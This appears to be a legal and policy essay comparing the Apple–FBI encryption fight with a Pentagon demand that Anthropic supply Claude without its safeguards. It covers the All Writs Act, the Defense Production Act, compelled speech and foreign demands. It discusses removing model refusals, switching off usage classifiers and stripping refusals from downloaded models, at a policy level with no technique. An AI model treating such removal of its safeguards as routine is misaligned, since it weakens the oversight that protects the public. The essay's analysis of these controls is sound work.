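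OpenAI's contract suggests that the Pentagon will sometimes accept a supplier that can monitor how its model is used. OpenAI says the department agreed, within a day of cutting off Anthropic, to let OpenAI run its own classifiers on a classified system, a power Anthropic did not have. The cases differ somewhat, since OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and its contract did not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA. But the department seems to have objected at least as much to Anthropic and its particular limits as to developer control in general.

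A compelled build would have less trust to rely on. As a compromise, a second key could go to an office outside the department, such as an inspector general, which would have to release it for any use the order covers. That office could read the logs and block any move of the build to new machines, but it would have no say in operations. The developer would get neither the logs nor the switch, and would have to rely on one part of the government to restrain another.

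## Repeat orders and demands from other governments

An independent office with a second key could keep officials from using a model with its safeguards removed beyond what the order allows, but it could not stop the government from issuing a wider order or another country from asking for the same thing. Apple's third premise, that governments will want the software again, therefore needs testing even if nobody copies the file.

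### Phones that kept coming

On 21 February 2016 James Comey, the FBI's director, wrote that the San Bernardino case was not about setting a precedent. Nine days later a member of the House Judiciary Committee asked him whether the FBI would return to the courts for help with other phones. Comey said "of course", if the All Writs Act allowed it. Both statements may have been sincere, since the FBI could want one phone opened and still use the precedent afterwards.

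Apple was already receiving similar orders. Its lawyer, Zwillinger (2016), sent a Brooklyn court a list of other All Writs Act orders that Apple had received while a case there was pending. Prosecutors in that case counted at least 70 earlier times since 2008 that Apple had extracted data from locked phones for investigators. Apple could do this on older versions of iOS, and investigators kept asking it to. This record is better evidence that orders would be repeated than any prediction, because it shows what investigators did when Apple had the means to help.

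The backlog also grew. The FBI claimed that it could not open 7,775 devices in fiscal year 2017. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the bureau had counted many of them more than once, and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Nobody has reported a second order like the one in San Bernardino. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help open two iPhones that had belonged to a gunman at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI got into them four months later without Apple. By then several companies sold police the means to open many iPhones, so investigators had less need for a court order. Apple was right that investigators would want more phones opened, but it did not foresee how often they would open them without its help.

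The US Department of Justice had dismissed the future burden on Apple as guesswork, but it was fairly predictable that later orders would take less work. Writing GovtOS would have taken a small team weeks, while adapting it to a second phone of the same model would have taken minutes. If judges weigh the burden of each order separately, as the government urged, Apple's objection was strongest before it had written GovtOS.

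A maker can try to avoid future orders by redesigning its product so that it cannot comply with them. The government's brief cited reports that Apple was already doing this with the iPhone. An AI developer cannot do the same with its own models, because nobody knows how to build a model that a developer with the weights and training data cannot train further.

### The New York refusal

The Brooklyn case concerned an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, a defendant in a drug case. The phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could have extracted data from it without writing a new operating system, and the government was asking for much less than in San Bernardino. On 29 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Orenstein (2016) held in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* that the All Writs Act did not permit the order, and that the discretionary factors would have weighed against it even if it had.

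The All Writs Act lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise their existing powers, provided the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Congress had debated whether to require companies like Apple to give this kind of help, and had not done so. Judge Orenstein concluded that the government wanted from a court what it had failed to get from Congress. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a summary by the law firm that represented Apple, quotes him describing the question as whether the Act resolves this issue "and many others like it yet to come". He was therefore considering the later cases that the government wanted judges to disregard.

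Ten days later, in the California case, the US Department of Justice argued that silence from Congress does not take away a court's power. It also cited appeals court decisions from 1979 and 1980 that upheld orders requiring telephone companies to program their equipment to trace calls. The later decision came from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind judges in California but not in Brooklyn, so the two iPhone cases could reasonably have ended differently.

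The government appealed Orenstein's ruling on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. Apple (2016) pointed out in its appeal brief that the government was still pressing for the data after Feng had pleaded guilty. In April someone supplied the passcode, and the government dropped the case. Orenstein's opinion doesn't bind other judges, though it may persuade them.

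The All Writs Act is of little use to a military that wants Claude, whichever judge was right. A court can use the Act only to support a matter already before it, such as a search warrant. A prosecutor might invoke it to make an AI company help with one suspect's account, but would have to go back to a judge for the next suspect. The Pentagon had no warrant to carry out and wanted a general-purpose tool.

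### What the Defense Production Act reaches

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry that do not depend on a court case. Rozenshtein thinks this would give the government a stronger legal position against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple.

President Biden had applied the Act to AI companies, but only through Title VII, to make them report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth's threat most likely rested on the stronger powers in Title I. Under that title, the government can make a company fill its orders before anyone else's, which agencies do regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the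 Korean War.

How far these powers extend depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If it wants only Claude without the two contractual prohibitions, the broad wording on conditions somewhat favours the government. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is a "slam dunk".

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the Act lets the government force companies to accept contracts for things they do not normally make. Baker answers that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it did not. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers under vague statutes. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical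 technology, which could cover retraining Claude.

| Demand | Power that might reach it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a phone under a search warrant | All Writs Act | Whether Congress left courts this power, and the burden on the company |
| Claude as sold, ahead of other customers | Defense Production Act, priority orders | None that is serious |
| Claude without the contract's prohibitions | Defense Production Act, priority orders or allocation | Whether the terms are part of the product |
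| A helpful-only model that already exists | Defense Production Act, compelled contracts or allocation | Anthropic has it but does not sell it |
| A newly trained model without refusals | Defense Production Act, compelled contracts | Whether the Act covers products a company does not make, and free speech |

Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could use that rule today to refuse an order for a helpful-only model, because it makes such models only for testing. But once it had supplied one to the Pentagon, another department could argue that Anthropic now supplies them. A court might refuse to count a model that the company delivered only under compulsion, but the first order would still weaken one of Anthropic's defences against the next.

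The Act no longer lets the government requisition property, which would be the most natural way to seize the weights. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers depend mainly on the company doing the work itself, so a government that wanted each new model would have to keep the developer working for it.

Joel Dodge, an expert quoted by Courthouse News, said that no president had ever used the Act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The outcome is therefore uncertain, but an order could still work because the Act carries criminal penalties. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can take days. Apple, by contrast, did not write the software it was ordered to write while it fought in court.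 If a developer delivers the weights and later wins, the court can cancel the order, but nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

The government may not need to issue an order. Baker observed that merely having a power is sometimes enough to get agreement, and the government can repeat a threat with almost no effort.

### The Act's present status

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. In December 2025 Congress moved its expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, changed that date to 11 December 2026. The draft was part of a stopgap spending bill that became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 8 October, after the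 old expiry date, President Trump announced up to $150 million in funding under the Act for oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

The Act therefore appears to be in force until 11 December, when it will lapse unless Congress renews it. A lapse would probably be short, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times and the latest gap lasted only from October to November 2025.

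If Congress extends the Defense Production Act for longer, it could also limit when the president can use it to compel companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act until September 2031. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

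The proposed limit is weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force at any time. It would at least require the government to connect its demand for a model to a particular emergency, and a court could examine that connection.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to supply risky technology for uses that could harm Americans. A House committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The amendment addressed retaliation, so the government would have kept its power to compel companies even if the amendment had passed.

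### Compelled speech

Apple also argued that computer code is speech, and that an order to write GovtOS would make the company express a view it rejected. The US Department of Justice replied that courts compel speech every day, for example when they summon witnesses. The department added that the judge had left Apple free to write the code however it liked, and that nobody outside Apple would read it. It relied mainly on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring universities that took federal money to admit military recruiters. The law governed what universities did, and any speech it required was incidental. The government argued that removing a phone's barriers was also conduct.

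Anthropic could make a stronger version of Apple's free-speech argument. GovtOS would only have removed a phone's limits on passcode guesses, whereas Anthropic's training shapes what Claude writes. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. If training choices resemble an editor's choices, forced retraining would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some automated selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

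The government's reply about the audience is still partly persuasive. Only officials and contractors would read the answers of a model with its safeguards removed on a classified network, and they would know that Anthropic had supplied the model under an order. The company could also publicly disagree. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not settle the question, because it concerned punishment for what the company had said, not an order to say something else.

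The speech objection might not succeed, but it is important for repeat orders because a constitutional right would protect Anthropic as well against the tenth order for a retrained model as against the first. An objection based on burden weakens with each order as the company gets used to the work. The speech objection would help much less against new contract terms, which don't change the model's answers.

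### Britain's order to Apple

Apple had also warned in 2016 that if it gave in to the FBI, it would have to give in to repressive governments too. The US Department of Justice answered that Apple faced foreign pressure because it chose to do business abroad, and that an American order would not change this. As evidence that Apple already cooperated, the department noted that China had asked about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and that Apple had provided data 74% of the time. The comparison was weak because most such requests come from police looking for lost or stolen phones, and giving them account records is very different from weakening a phone's protections.

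Britain later provided a better test. Its Investigatory Powers Act, passed in November 2016, lets the government serve a company with a technical capability notice, requiring it to maintain the means to hand over data in readable form. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly served one on Apple the month before. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a user's iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. It reportedly covered users anywhere in the world and demanded a general capability rather than help with one account.

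Apple did not build it. Later that month the company stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, so Apple could read their backups and police could obtain them with a warrant. Apple also challenged the notice before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, and in April the tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new notice in early September, this time limited to British users.

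These events support the U.S. government's view that foreign pressure on Apple doesn't depend on American precedent. Britain made its demand under its own law, though no American court had established that Apple must weaken its products. The events also support Apple's view that such demands persist, since Britain made another within weeks of reportedly giving up.

They also point to a problem with setting a precedent, one that neither side discussed much in 2016. American officials objected to the British notice partly because it threatened Americans' data, and their objections seem to have helped get it narrowed. Those objections would have been harder to make if the US government had forced Apple to write GovtOS. An American order may therefore weaken American resistance to foreign demands more than it inspires such demands.

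### Foreign demands for AI models

Nobody has publicly reported a British notice, or any similar order, that required an AI developer to remove a model's safeguards. The British power would be poorly suited to this because it is designed to obtain people's communications and data, not a tool that refuses fewer requests.

Other governments also have less reason to make demands of Anthropic than they had to make them of Apple. A government that wanted an iPhone opened in 2016 needed Apple's help or a flaw in Apple's security, whereas one that wants an unrestricted model can download a Chinese one and remove its refusals cheaply. It would need Anthropic only for the extra ability of the newest Claude. The United States could also forbid Anthropic to comply. The export controls of June 2026 showed that it was willing to keep Anthropic's strongest models from foreigners, and it would presumably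 resist a foreign order for the weights too.

A foreign government could more easily copy an order to switch off classifiers for its own accounts, since the weights would stay on the developer's servers and the developer would only have to change a setting. A developer that already did this for American agencies could not claim that it was difficult. It could still refuse and leave the country, much as Apple withdrew its encryption setting from Britain, if it could afford to lose the revenue from customers there.

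A government with a domestic AI company does not face these obstacles. France could turn to Mistral, and China to any of several developers. An American order might make such demands easier to justify at home, though Britain's conduct suggests that governments will make them without an American example.

### One build for many uses

GovtOS would have needed a new signature from Apple for every phone. Each signature would have given Apple a chance to object and a judge a chance to consider whether access to that phone justified the burden. A government that held a copy of Claude with its safeguards removed would face no such checkpoint. If 2,000 officials each sent it 20 requests a day, it would answer 40,000 requests a day without a new order for any of them.

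AI therefore reduces the need for repeat orders, but this does little to contain the demand, because the government can extend the use of a build it already holds by adding users or connecting new data. A department that obtained Claude to analyse foreign intelligence could start using it on domestic threats by issuing an internal memorandum. The order's terms might forbid this, but no outside party would have to approve the change first. With phones, a growing number of orders would at least have shown courts and the public how often the government used the capability.

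Only the president and the departments acting under presidential authority can use the Defense Production Act, and only for national defence, so the district attorneys who backed the FBI in 2016 could not use it to order a model. But the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the House bill would put more emphasis on public health. A single model could therefore serve several departments with quite different work.

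The government would need repeat orders mainly because Anthropic keeps releasing new versions. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by early December. If each version needed its own order, a court could review the demand several times a year. The government could avoid this repeated review by compelling Anthropic to accept a contract that covered every successor for several years. Anthropic would then have one main chance to challenge the arrangement, before anyone knew what the later models could do.

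An order that names one version, one department and an end date could restore some of the control that Apple's signatures provided. The Pentagon would then need a new order for each version, and it would dislike the delays, since a model's lead in general ability over downloadable ones lasts only about three months. But each new order would let a judge consider that version's abilities, which may be far more dangerous than those of the model in the original order.
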